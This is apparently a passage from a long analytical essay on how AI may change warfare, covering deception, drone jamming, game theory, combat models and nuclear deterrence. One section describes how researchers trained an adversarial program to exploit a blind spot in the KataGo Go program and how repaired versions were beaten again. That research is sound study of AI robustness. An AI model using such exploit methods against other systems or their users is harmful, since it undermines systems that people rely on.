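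The war in Ukraine supports both sides of this argument. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, examines the war in New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025), which describes the spread of precise weapons guided by military and commercial sensors. The report says one trend changing deception is a "signature battle" over what each side's sensors can detect. It is now very hard to move vehicles near the front unseen. Yet in August 2024 Ukraine gathered thousands of troops near the border and surprised the Russian defenders of the Kursk region. In 2022 Ukraine talked openly about an offensive at Kherson, and Russia moved units south to meet it. Ukraine did attack there, but it also broke through the weakened Russian lines near Kharkiv.

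In both offensives the Russians could see a good deal but misjudged what it meant. Better sensors help less with misjudgment, because the same troops and vehicles can be preparing to attack, defend or deceive. RAND's conclusion about hiding is a preliminary assessment based mostly on theory. It seems more likely to hold for hiding intentions, and for forces that can afford many decoys, than for a column of tanks on an open road.

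### How amateurs beat a champion Go program

In November 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues published *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained a program solely to beat KataGo, which plays Go better than any person. The program could play unlimited games against a copy of KataGo that never changed, and it could look up how that copy would respond to any position. The final version won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

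Amateurs could beat the attacker at Go. Its trick relies on the rule that a group of stones is captured when it has no empty points next to it. The attacker leaves a small group for KataGo to surround with a ring of stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. A human player would see the danger, but KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without help from a computer.

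In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tried to repair KataGo, then trained new attackers against each repaired version.

| Defence | Win rate of a newly trained attacker |
| --- | --- |
| Training on examples of the ring trick | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 81% |
| A different kind of neural network | 78% |

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. The developers knew what the weakness was and still could not remove it, which is more worrying than the original defeat.

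The evidence on newer systems is mixed. Ataraxos did much better against Niemeijer at Stratego than KataGo did against Pelrine at Go. But Pelrine used a trick that a program had found, while Niemeijer had to look for weaknesses alone. Nobody appears to have published a similar attack on Ataraxos or on the language models of late 2026. Those models can write programs to check their own predictions, and a simple program that counted the empty points around the ring would have prevented KataGo's defeat. But the models may have other blind spots that nobody has used a program to look for.

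An enemy in war would usually lack the researchers' biggest advantage, unlimited practice against an exact copy. That may be less true of Maven, which now uses some open-weight models. Anyone can download those and look for inputs that mislead them. The Pentagon's data and instructions would still be secret, and attacks often work less well on a different system. The KataGo attacker won only a few percent of its games against two other Go programs. Even so, an attacker could start by practicing on a copy of one part of the system.

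### Jamming in Ukraine

Opponents in a real war also look for such weaknesses, and sometimes find them within weeks. After visiting Ukraine, Scharre (2024) told a conference in his talk *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* that most drones there were still remotely piloted. These drones are useless without their radio links, so both sides had turned to jamming.

One answer to jamming is the self-steering software that Joshi described. By Joshi's figures, it cuts the number of drones an average pilot needs for each hit from between five and seven to just over one. Another answer is to control the drone through a long optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect. Russia began using such drones widely in 2024, and Ukraine soon followed.

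There are better figures for how fast the advantage can disappear, but they are for an artillery shell, the American Excalibur, which finds its target by satellite navigation. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur hit 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it and 6 percent six weeks later, after the Russians had adapted their jamming.

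A planning system that still used the first figure would assign two shells to a target and report a 91 percent chance of at least one hit. The true chance would be about 12 percent, and reaching 91 percent would take about 39 shells. Even a careful check of the data's source would not have revealed the problem, because the original figure came from real combat and was correct when someone entered it. The shell's early success led to the distribution shift by giving the Russians a reason to work on stopping it.

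A planning system can partly compensate for outdated data by giving recent results more weight. If ten shells in a row miss, the 70 percent figure is almost certainly out of date, since at that hit rate the chance of ten straight misses is about 1 in 170,000. A program could detect the change within a day if gun crews reported every miss. In practice, crews often can't see where a shell landed, and when they are under fire, reporting is less urgent than their other tasks.

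### What local commanders know

RAND expects mission command, the US military's practice of having senior leaders set objectives and local units decide how to achieve them, to survive even if AI can read every report at once. It rejects the idea that a single headquarters would then run the whole war. According to ScienceBlog's account of the RAND report, a headquarters is limited mainly by a lack of information, whereas AI adds thinking power. Forward units and headquarters each know things the other does not.

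During the German advance in 1940, for example, General Heinz Guderian's superiors ordered his tanks to halt on 17 May because they feared a French attack from the south. Guderian could see how disorganized the French were. He protested, got permission for a "reconnaissance in force", and used it to keep going towards the Channel. The halt order was reasonable for people who had only maps and late reports, and a cleverer staff with the same information might well have given it too.

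AI can reduce this gap by carrying information in both directions. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, an article from the US Army War College's press, describes a Ukrainian officer who requests a strike on a ravine through DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield software. The officer sees only what the mission requires, while analysts at headquarters continue to study the overall situation.

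On a quiet day with good radio links, a headquarters watching every drone's video might soon know more than the officer on the ground. But an enemy will jam those links when the fighting is heaviest, so the headquarters is likely to know least when commanders there most want to take control. Some knowledge also never gets into a report, such as which company is too tired to attack again tonight. Small AI models that run on local equipment would strengthen the forward units too, because they would still work without the link.

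RAND's argument does not show that every decision should stay local. Headquarters is usually the better place to decide which front gets the last long-range missiles, since no local unit can see the other fronts. Minab is also a warning about delegation, because the people with the right information had no effective way to stop those choosing the targets.

### Which side learns sooner

The best reply to all these difficulties is that AI also helps the side being deceived. A wooden launcher may look right to a camera, but it has no warm engine, sends no radio signals and receives no fuel deliveries. In the earlier example, only 17 percent of the targets flagged by one sensor were real. Suppose the finder has three different sensors, each as good as that one and independent of the others, and flags only what passes all three. About 17 launchers and 22 decoys would pass, so 43 percent of the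 flagged targets would be real, though the finder would miss three launchers instead of one. The hider would then have to build more expensive decoys that also imitate heat and radio signals.

AI can also check thousands of reports for contradictions, such as a brigade that talks constantly on the radio but uses no fuel. Intelligence officers have always done this, but only for a few cases at a time. Both sides can use this, as they can most of these advantages.

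SCSP concludes that the fastest learner wins, and that a force able to change its methods overnight will crush one that takes years to buy equipment. This is roughly right, but the advantage depends on relative speed. Suppose one side needs 12 weeks to field each new method and the other needs six weeks to counter it. The first side then has a working method for six weeks out of every 12. If AI halves both periods, it still has one only half the time. If AI halves only the first side's period, the next method is ready just as the old one fails, and the advantage becomes permanent.

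AI will speed up some parts of that cycle more than others. It can find a pattern in the day's failures and write new software by the evening, but building a new jammer, delivering it and training people to use it will still take weeks. The side with better AI should therefore gain most where new software is enough, as with a drone's guidance, and least where it needs a new shell. That side can also make its methods harder to learn by varying them at random, which game theorists call a mixed strategy.

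Learning also requires people to admit mistakes and share what they find. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command restricted the results of its interviews after Minab to a handful of officers, although commanders still striking Iran could have used them to avoid a similar error. As of early July, the Pentagon had not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the full review that normally follows a notable strike. An official said the independent investigation was meant to replace it. More than four months into the war, the people choosing targets still had not received a full account of its worst known targeting error.

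## How much a better plan can win

If both sides in a war have accurate data and similar weapons and learn equally fast, the side with the better planner has an advantage. In an essay of 24 November 2025, the political scientist Weisiger argues that this advantage is real but easy to overstate. An AGI might outdo human commanders by making better decisions or by making them faster. Better decisions have to work against an enemy who plays a mixed strategy, using each option in a set proportion, so that no single plan is sure to win. Faster decisions help less than one might expect because modern firepower destroys weapons quickly, and an army can't keep losing them faster than it can replace them.

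### A choice between north and south

A small game shows how much an unpredictable enemy limits a clever attacker. An attacker can strike in the north or the south, and the defender has enough troops to guard only one. The table shows the attacker's chance of success.

| | Defender guards the north | Defender guards the south |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack in the north | 20% | 80% |
| Attack in the south | 60% | 10% |

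An attacker who always goes north will win only 20 percent of the time once the defender notices the habit. Tossing a coin is much safer, since it gives 40 percent if the defender guards the north and 45 percent if the defender guards the south. The best mix is the proportion p of northern attacks that gives the same result in both cases:

0.2p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p)

This gives p = 5/11, or about 45 percent, and the attacker then wins about 42 percent of the time. The defender can hold any attacker, however clever, to that figure by guarding the north 7 times out of 11, because attacks in the north and south then succeed equally often. Perfect play guarantees the attacker less than two percentage points more than flipping a coin does.

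The attacker can do better if something else changes. The last two rows of the next table add a western route, which works 70 percent of the time if the defender leaves it open and 10 percent of the time if not.

| What changes | Attacker's best chance |
| --- | --- |
| The defender guards each side half the time | 50% |
| The defender always guards the north | 60% |
| A spy reveals where the troops are, and the defender doesn't know | 67% |
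| The attacker finds the western route, which the defender hasn't considered | 70% |
| The defender learns about the western route and plans for it | 51% |

An attacker therefore gains far more from a defender's mistakes and from new options than from calculating the right mix. Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web was a new option, since the Russian bases were not ready for drones launched from nearby trucks. In the game, the western route keeps some of its value even after the defender knows about it, because the defender must now guard three places with the same troops.

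In Weisiger's example of France in 1940, the Germans attacked through the Ardennes, an option the French had already considered. In a 1938 map exercise, General Prételat had the Germans reaching the Meuse in about 60 hours, which the high command thought far too pessimistic. In 1940 the Germans took about that long. The French had also sent their Seventh Army, originally part of the reserve, to the far north, so they had little left to send to Sedan.

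The German plan was a gamble, but the odds were better than many German generals believed. A planner who could forecast how slowly the French would react would have known that. The plan would still have been risky, but knowing the odds greatly helps someone who has to choose between gambles.

The game also leaves out much of what a good planner does, because it treats the chances of success as fixed. Better timing, reconnaissance and supply would raise them. If better preparation added ten percentage points to every cell in the first table, the attacker's ceiling would rise from 42 to 52 percent. Weisiger's point about unpredictability limits the gains from choosing where to attack, but not those from preparing the attack well.

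Real defenders are also far from perfect. Game theorists use Colonel Blotto games to study how to divide troops among several fronts when the side with more troops on a front wins it. *Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game* (Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue, 2021) applies one to a Pentagon idea for fighting with many small units that can combine in different ways. Six battalions can be divided among three fronts in 28 ways, but 60 battalions can be divided among ten fronts in about 57 billion ways, and no human staff can work out how often to use each. The staff will fall back on habits, which a machine might learn to exploit.

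Human champions lost heavily to machines at poker and Stratego, where a perfect player would at least have broken even, so even the best people were making serious mistakes. Generals probably make more, because they get less practice. Weisiger's ceiling applies against a perfect enemy, and a human staff without AI is unlikely to be perfect. An AI's advantage would shrink once both sides had similar machines.

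### 300 good aircraft against 950 cheap ones

A better planner may also be outnumbered. During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote equations for a battle in which everyone can shoot at everyone else. If side A's units each destroy enemies at a rate a, and side B's at a rate b, the two sides shrink as follows:

dA/dt = −bB  and  dB/dt = −aA

It follows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle, so a side wins if its quality multiplied by the square of its size is greater than the enemy's. Doubling a force's quality doubles its strength, but doubling its size quadruples its strength, because the extra units add fire and also spread the enemy's fire over more targets.

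Burdette and colleagues use this "square law" in their RAND report to compare quantity with quality. In their example, as ScienceBlog describes it, 300 autonomous fighters, each worth nine enemy aircraft, meet an enemy force of 950 cheaper aircraft. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the cheaper force's is 950², or 902,500. The cheaper force wins with about 304 aircraft left.

In the formula, each of the better fighters kills nine times as fast as an enemy does, but more than three enemies are shooting at it. The exchange therefore starts at about 2.8 kills per loss and averages just over two. ScienceBlog instead describes the better fighter as killing nine enemies for each loss. At that rate, the fighters would destroy all 950 enemies and lose only about 106 of their own.

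RAND's factor of nine matches its estimate for the German Me 262 jet against the American P-51D Mustang in 1945. The analysts suspect that nobody can get a much larger advantage in quality over a sophisticated enemy. That limit may be too low, since The Strategist's *Geek of the week* describes an earlier RAND analysis with a 27-to-1 advantage. But the larger force won in that analysis too. By the square law, a side needs just over five times as many aircraft to overcome that advantage.

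Cheap robots make such numbers easier to afford. RAND estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. For the same money, a side could have 4.7 robots for each crewed jet, and each jet would have to be 22 times as lethal as a robot to break even.

### How a plan can break the square law

The law assumes that every unit can find and shoot at an enemy, that all of them start fighting at once, and that losses continue steadily until one side is gone. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, from the US Army War College's press, notes that concentrating forces stops helping when there is no room for another unit to move and fire. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) lists other things that can profoundly change a battle, including weather, errors of judgement and luck.

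The same paper gives a "linear law" for hand-to-hand fighting and for artillery fire into an area, in which a force's strength grows only in proportion to its numbers. By that law, RAND's 300 fighters would win with 194 left. In records of air combat from the Battle of Britain, the Pacific war and Korea, massing aircraft did not bring the extra firepower that the square law predicts. Drones that share everything they see might fit the square law better than pilots did, but RAND's example is not a reliable forecast.

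A good plan can give one side an advantage by breaking the law's assumptions. If the 950 aircraft arrive in two equal groups, and the fighters destroy the first before the second appears, the fighters win with about 200 left. The forces are so evenly matched that delaying only 52 of the cheaper aircraft until the rest were destroyed would be just enough for the fighters to win. Splitting the enemy this way helps more than most improvements to the fighters would.

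Surprise can matter even more when weapons arrive in salvos. Wayne Hughes, a naval tactics expert, developed a simple model of missile battles at sea. Suppose two fleets have five ships each. Every ship fires four missiles and can shoot down three, and any hit sinks a ship. If both fleets fire at once, each shoots down 15 of the 20 missiles fired at it, the other five get through, and both fleets sink. If one fleet fires first, it sinks the other and loses nothing. If every ship could shoot down four missiles, no ship would sink, whichever fleet fired first.

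*Characterising the Difference between Complex Adaptive and Conventional Combat Models* discusses a carrier battle that the attrition equations could not explain, because the result depended largely on which side caught the other's carriers. At Midway in June 1942, for example, American dive-bombers wrecked three of Japan's four carriers within minutes. The Americans knew roughly where to wait because they had read Japanese signals, but the timing of the attack was partly luck.

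### Skill against numbers in real battles

Stephen Biddle's 2004 book *Military Power* makes the best-known case that how an army uses its forces matters more than its size or technology. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) explains how the book sorts theories of victory by whether they emphasize numbers, technology or the use of forces, which it calls "force employment". Biddle argues that since 1918 successful armies have survived modern firepower by spreading out, using cover, keeping reserves and coordinating small units with artillery and tanks. Armies that can't do this well suffer more as weapons improve.

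The Gulf War of 1991 shows that analysts can be badly wrong when they mostly count equipment. Iraq had a large, well-armed army, and every prewar estimate of American losses was more than double the true figure, with some official estimates more than 200 times too high. Biddle concludes that standard measures of military power predict results no better than a coin flip.

Other researchers disagree. *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013) found that relative military capability was the most powerful and consistent predictor of victory in wars between states. In *On the Production of Victory*, Rotte and Schmidt (2002) concluded that numerical superiority has remained crucial in battles throughout history, although leadership, morale and surprise also affect the result. Michael Beckley argues that economically developed countries field more effective forces, and that skill itself comes largely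 from wealth. If so, some of what looks like better generalship comes from a more developed economy.

The Dupuy Institute adds that nobody has proved either the square law or the rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's numbers, and that predictions based on force employment have also done poorly. A theory that attributes a defeat to the loser's poor fighting is hard to test unless someone assessed the armies' skill beforehand.

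In the Dupuy Institute's data on modern battles, attackers with between half as many troops as the defender and an equal number won 42 percent of 77 engagements. (The match with the ceiling in the north–south game is a coincidence.) Attackers with between a quarter and half as many troops won two of nine. Outnumbered attackers won surprisingly often, but these figures probably overstate their chances in general, because commanders rarely attack a larger force unless they expect some other advantage.

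In *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule versus 243 Battles 1600-1900*, Lawrence (2019) found 12 battles where the attacker had close to three times as many troops as the defender. The attacker won nine. In the other three (Buena Vista, Inkerman and Belfort), the defenders arguably had better training and experience. With only 12 battles, the attacker's true win rate could be anywhere from about 43 to 95 percent.

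Analysts have put a number on surprise, which is one form of skill. The Dupuy Institute's *The Combat Value of Surprise* (2018) reports that the historian Trevor Dupuy multiplied a force's combat power by about 2.2 for complete surprise and 1.1 for minor surprise. A fully surprised enemy would therefore need more than twice the troops to be as strong as the attacker. Dupuy chose these values by judgement, based on the gap between what the models predicted and what happened, then never checked them against the data. They may also include the effects of other factors the models left out.

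Dupuy also graded generals, giving Robert E. Lee 10 for generalship at Chancellorsville in 1863 and the Union's Joseph Hooker 5, on the assumption that Union and Confederate soldiers were equally good (the Dupuy Institute reprints the argument). These grades are nearly circular, since the main evidence for them is that Lee won. But Lee's plan was brilliant. He divided an army much smaller than Hooker's and sent a large part of it around Hooker's open flank.

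Lee won at Chancellorsville but lost a larger share of his army than Hooker did: about 13,000 of 60,000 men, compared with about 17,000 of more than 130,000. The Union could also replace its men more easily, so the Confederacy could not sustain many victories like that.

Skill is easier to measure at the level of a single weapon. Joshi says in Schneider's interview that elite Ukrainian drone pilots hit 70 to 75 percent of the time, about four times the rate of average ones. By the square law, quadrupling the hit rate has the same effect as doubling the number of drones. Self-steering software gives an average pilot a hit rate at least as high as an elite pilot's, so an army with the software gets much less benefit from its elite pilots.

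### What can be replaced

A clever plan can use up weapons much faster than industry makes them. The United States planned to buy 86 fighters in fiscal year 2025, 72 percent fewer than in 1985, according to CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law*. At that rate, replacing the 300 fighters in RAND's example would take about three and a half years. Layton, in the *Air & Space Power Journal*, calls forces built this way "one-shot air forces". They suited American plans of the 1950s for a nuclear war that was expected to be too short for factories to replace losses.

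Defensive weapons are also expensive. EurAsian Times reports that a Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million and that crews often use them against mass-produced Shahed drones. Estimates of a Shahed's price vary, but at $35,000 each, an attacker could buy about 114 for the cost of one interceptor. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that strategic advantage increasingly goes to whoever can keep forcing an opponent into such exchanges over time.

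However, comparing the price of an interceptor with the price of the drone it destroys can mislead. An interceptor that saves a $100 million radar is worth its price, even if the drone was cheap. Running out of interceptors is a more serious problem, because the next drone or missile then gets through. A planner can make the supply last longer by leaving some drones to guns or jammers, and AI should be good at choosing which ones, but it can't increase the number of interceptors available.

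Lacey's scenario for an AGI war, published in Small Wars Journal, runs into the same problem. He describes a first wave of a few million drones, with millions more close behind. He reports that Ukraine makes eight million a year. At that rate, replacing a wave of three million would take about four and a half months. Lacey thinks American industry could make hundreds of millions if organized for war, which would cut this to days. But he concedes that both sides may run out of drones and missiles before either wins.

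For this reason, production may matter more than planning in a long war between large powers. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, a 2026 article from the US Army War College's press, warns that American superiority will fade during extended operations if enemies adapt and manufacture faster. RAND's *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) is more hopeful, and suggests that large numbers of cheap unmanned systems could let the United States defeat a major power that has larger forces.

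Expensive weapons can still be worth buying. An enemy who fears a superior weapon flies farther to avoid it, keeps aircraft back and spends money on protection, and so fights less effectively even without losing anything. The subtitle of CSBA's *Quality Has a Quality All Its Own* calls this benefit "virtual attrition value". Lanchester's equations leave it out, and good planning can increase it, for example by making the enemy unsure where the best weapons are.

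### Prepared and unprepared opponents

Ukraine's offensives of 2022 and 2023 make an unusually good comparison because largely the same army attacked the same enemy. Near Kharkiv in September 2022, Ukrainian forces broke through a thinly held line and retook thousands of square kilometres in about a month. In the summer of 2023 they attacked towards the Sea of Azov, after working through the plan with American and British officers in a series of wargames. The Russians expected the attack and had spent months laying minefields and digging trenches there. Ukraine gained a few hundred square kilometres in about five months.

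The comparison is imperfect because Russia had also called up several hundred thousand more men in between, and people still argue about whether Ukraine should have concentrated its attack in one direction. A better plan might have gained more ground or lost fewer vehicles, but it probably would not have reached the sea without more aircraft, mine-clearing equipment and shells. Weisiger argues more generally that clever planning alone cannot overcome prepared defenders. An AGI might be able to find the route with the fewest losses, but those losses would still be heavy.

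AI may even make such an enemy harder to attack. Weisiger expects well-supplied defensive positions that use advanced AI to become more dangerous to approach. In the north–south game, halving the attacker's chance of breaking through the guarded side lowers the ceiling only from 42 to 38 percent, because most of the attacker's successes come from the unguarded side. If AI also helped the defender move reserves there quickly, the ceiling would fall much further.

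Against a weak or unprepared enemy, the better planner can win quickly and with few losses, as the Americans did against Iraq's army in 2003, and AI will probably widen the gap. By the 2030s, a country that ignores AI altogether may be in a position similar to Iraq's. Weisiger thinks the gap between an AGI-equipped force and another advanced force would be much smaller, partly because ordinary AI already provides many of the benefits of speed.

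Weisiger sees cyberattack as the most plausible area for an AGI to outperform people by a wide margin. Each unknown flaw in a defender's software gives the attacker an option the defender has not considered, and a machine can search for millions of such flaws. The main limit he gives is that an AGI has no reliable way into computers cut off from outside networks. The Stuxnet worm did get into Iran's isolated enrichment plant at Natanz, probably on a portable drive, but that operation took years and only delayed Iran's nuclear programme.

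A better planner should expect its largest gains early in a war, before a competent enemy has seen its methods and responded by spreading out forces and strengthening weak points. It can gain again whenever it finds a method the enemy hasn't seen. Between prepared opponents of similar strength, better planning would more often reduce losses and wasted ammunition than bring a quick victory. Over a long war, those savings could still decide which side runs out of forces or ammunition first. Nuclear weapons limit even a decisive advantage, because a losing country may still be able to destroy the winner's cities.

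## Nuclear retaliation and political aims

Nuclear deterrence means that fear of retaliation usually keeps rivals from threatening a nuclear-armed country's survival. It depends on second-strike capability, a nuclear force's ability to retaliate after being attacked. If AI took that ability away, a better planner could win far more than the battles and campaigns described so far.

### What a disarming strike would have to achieve

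Nuclear powers protect their weapons in different ways. The United States spreads its weapons across underground silos, submarines and bombers, while Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists what an attacker would have to do to all of these at the same time. The table combines that list with the problem of command links.

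| Target | What protects it | What the attacker would have to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missiles in silos | Thick concrete, and crews who can launch quickly | Hit each silo almost exactly, before its missile leaves |
| Missiles on trucks | Movement, tunnels, netting and decoys | Know where every truck is at the same moment |
| Submarines | The size of the ocean and their own silence | Find and sink every one on patrol |
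| Command links | Deep bunkers, aircraft and separate networks | Block every route by which an order could arrive |
| Missiles that survive | Numbers, speed and decoy warheads | Shoot them all down |

A land-based missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Some governments may retaliate sooner, because they plan to fire as soon as their sensors report an attack.

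Suppose an attacker has a 95 percent chance of sinking each of six submarines and a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 trucks. If these chances are independent, the attacker has only a 27 percent chance of destroying all of them. The submarines matter most, since each can carry as many as 200 warheads. If one escaped and launched 100 warheads, a missile defence would need a 99.3 percent chance of stopping each one to have even a 50 percent chance of stopping them all.

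Killing the enemy's leaders would not necessarily prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the captain opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch a response if the leadership appeared to be dead.

Strategists disagree about how many surviving warheads are enough to deter an attack. Most academics think a few are enough, because no political gain is worth losing several cities. US governments have long preferred "damage limitation", the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, so forces that can reduce the loss are worth having. AI that could destroy 90 percent of an enemy's arsenal would be nearly useless on the first view and valuable on the second. The disagreement is about how much loss a leader would accept, so more intelligence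 about the arsenal won't resolve it.

### How AI could expose hidden weapons

Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress, putting it fifty years beyond the level expected when the US Navy's planned Columbia-class missile submarines retire. The Navy would not yet have sent the last of the twelve submarines on its first deployment.

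This is an illustration and not a forecast, but it has some research behind it. Superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, make very sensitive detectors of the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull. Today's versions need extreme cold, which makes them hard to use at sea. AI is beginning to help researchers look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, though Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough in February 2026.

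If a sensing breakthrough produced one method that revealed all six submarines whenever it worked, the attacker's chance of sinking them all would be close to 95 percent, compared with 74 percent if each search succeeded or failed independently. But a single countermeasure that defeated the method would hide all six again.

Pimpale argues that the high cost of countering nuclear forces has protected them more than physical limits have. By the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of military hardware by 90% for the country that leads in AI. That country could then afford satellites and underwater drones to follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could also carry much smaller warheads and kill far fewer civilians, which might make leaders less reluctant to use them.

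The example in Pimpale's cost argument assumes a larger cut than Pimpale forecasts. In the example, AI cuts the cost of an interceptor a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000, while the missile it stops costs $1 million. The tenfold cut that Pimpale forecasts would only make the two cost the same.

Even a tenfold cut in prices looks difficult on Pimpale's own figures, which come from the accounts of two rocket companies. If AI made all their research and administration free, 31 to 51 percent of their costs would remain, so prices would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the cut would have to come from cheaper manufacturing and parts. Pimpale has some evidence that this is possible, since a device that detects which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand.

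Another disadvantage of interceptors in orbit is that most of them are on the wrong side of the Earth when a missile takes off. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an internet forum, says that reliably stopping a single North Korean Hwasong-18 would take more than 1,600 interceptors. Russia's newest missile submarines carry 16 missiles each, so at that rate, stopping the missiles from one submarine would take more than 25,000. Stopping missiles that climb faster than the Hwasong-18 would take even more.

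### Physics, countermeasures and a strike nobody can test

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed disarming strikes in an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in November 2025. They think AI will help an attacker with almost every part of such a strike but probably won't make it reliable.

Some of their reasons are physical. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly listen for submarines. This is getting harder as submarines become quieter and commercial shipping makes the oceans noisier. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they have collided with each other underwater. AI could combine sonar, magnetic readings and satellite images of faint wakes, but it would need sensors across tens of millions of square miles, including waters where the enemy could sabotage them.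 On land, some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, so an attacker who knows exactly where one is may still be unable to destroy it.

The defender can also respond, often cheaply. A navy can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. An army can put netting over roads, build decoy trucks or drive the real ones faster. Winter-Levy stresses that a state can do this even if its AI is worse than its rival's. It only has to leave the attacker unsure, because the attacker needs to be nearly certain of success.

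As with Spider's Web, an attacker cannot rehearse on the real target and knows too little about such secret systems to simulate them well. Even testing malicious software on a rival's nuclear command network could look like the start of a war. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to trust that the AI was right, and that it had identified every decoy, before launching hundreds of warheads.

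This last argument seems the strongest because better AI does little to weaken it. A more capable AI would make fewer mistakes, but a leader would still have no record of successful disarming strikes against which to judge the AI's confidence. The physical arguments, by contrast, could fail if someone discovers a new way of sensing.

### Where they differ on facts and where on timing

The main factual disagreement is about whether submarines can be tracked. Pimpale thinks large numbers of radar and laser satellites, together with underwater drones, could find and follow them. Winter-Levy thinks detection will remain probabilistic, and cites work by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to stay reliable for at least 20 years. They also differ on whether AI can make missile defence cheaper than missiles. Winter-Levy mentions an American system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years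 and stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Pruet and colleagues take no firm position on either question and want research to reduce the uncertainty.

Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast the threatened country adapts. If the advantage comes first, the country is vulnerable until it adapts. In a similar case, from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times surprisingly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic, but it was never good enough for a disarming strike. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that their conclusions might no longer hold if AI went from below human ability to far above it within months.

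Rivals could see a country launching thousands of satellites or spreading sensors across the ocean, and would have years to respond, but they might see nothing if an AI became much better at analysing the pictures and signals that the country already collects. This makes missile-carrying trucks a more urgent worry than submarines, because satellites already photograph roads and nobody yet has sensors throughout the ocean.

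*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position in between. It argues that a disarming strike is too uncertain to attempt, but that deterrence only buys time, which is useful only to a country that can build its own advanced AI. China could use the time to protect its forces. Russia, which the essay regards as unable to compete in AI, would fall further behind until its nuclear weapons were almost its only source of influence. That may happen, but Russia would not necessarily obey. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea have a combined economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's and still cannot make North Korea give up what it cares about most.

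### Attacks prompted by a mistaken belief

A country may act on a threat that does not exist. Suppose its leaders rate the harm of domination by a rival with superior AI at 100, on some scale of their own. Sabotaging the rival's data centres now would prevent this but provoke retaliation, whose harm they rate at 30. They should attack if they think the chance of domination is otherwise above 30 percent. The decision depends on what they believe the chance to be, so a false rumour could start a war.

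Pruet and colleagues describe two versions of the problem. If AI's benefits grow gradually with investment, the trailing country loses more by attacking than by waiting. If a small lead suddenly brings a decisive advantage, waiting may look worse. A government that can't tell which version it faces may prepare for the second. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, likewise treats beliefs about AI progress as a separate influence on the risks governments take.

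Such beliefs have misled governments before. In the late 1950s many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. It had only a handful, but the belief helped justify a large American build-up. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, then decided against it. Fear of a rival's future weapons can lead to expensive and dangerous preparations even when it does not lead to an attack.

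Pimpale expects frightened governments to build more warheads, allow less time for decisions and rely more on launching at the first warning. Winter-Levy adds that they might let lower-ranking officers order a launch in case the enemy cuts their links to headquarters. These steps make a second strike more secure but an accidental war more likely. Governments could take all of them even if no one builds an AI that can find a submarine.

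*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace, an idea it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to gain sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work), its rivals would disable the project. They could begin with spying and secretly sabotaging the AI's training, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. Each country would expect this, so none would try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in this situation and should make it safer by agreeing on what each step means, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections.

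A major objection is that nobody can say when a project has become dangerous enough to attack. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a company can add computing power a little at a time without crossing an obvious line. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reviews this objection and the reply that vague threats can also deter. For example, Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, and is probably more careful as a result.

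The reply has some merit, but vagueness also makes it easier to attack a harmless project by mistake. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 percent chance that it would then sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance of the whole sequence. The numbers are one person's judgement, but they show how much has to go right for the proposal to work. If China attacked and the United States did not back down, the proposal would have helped cause the war it was meant to prevent.

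### What the United States wanted from Iran

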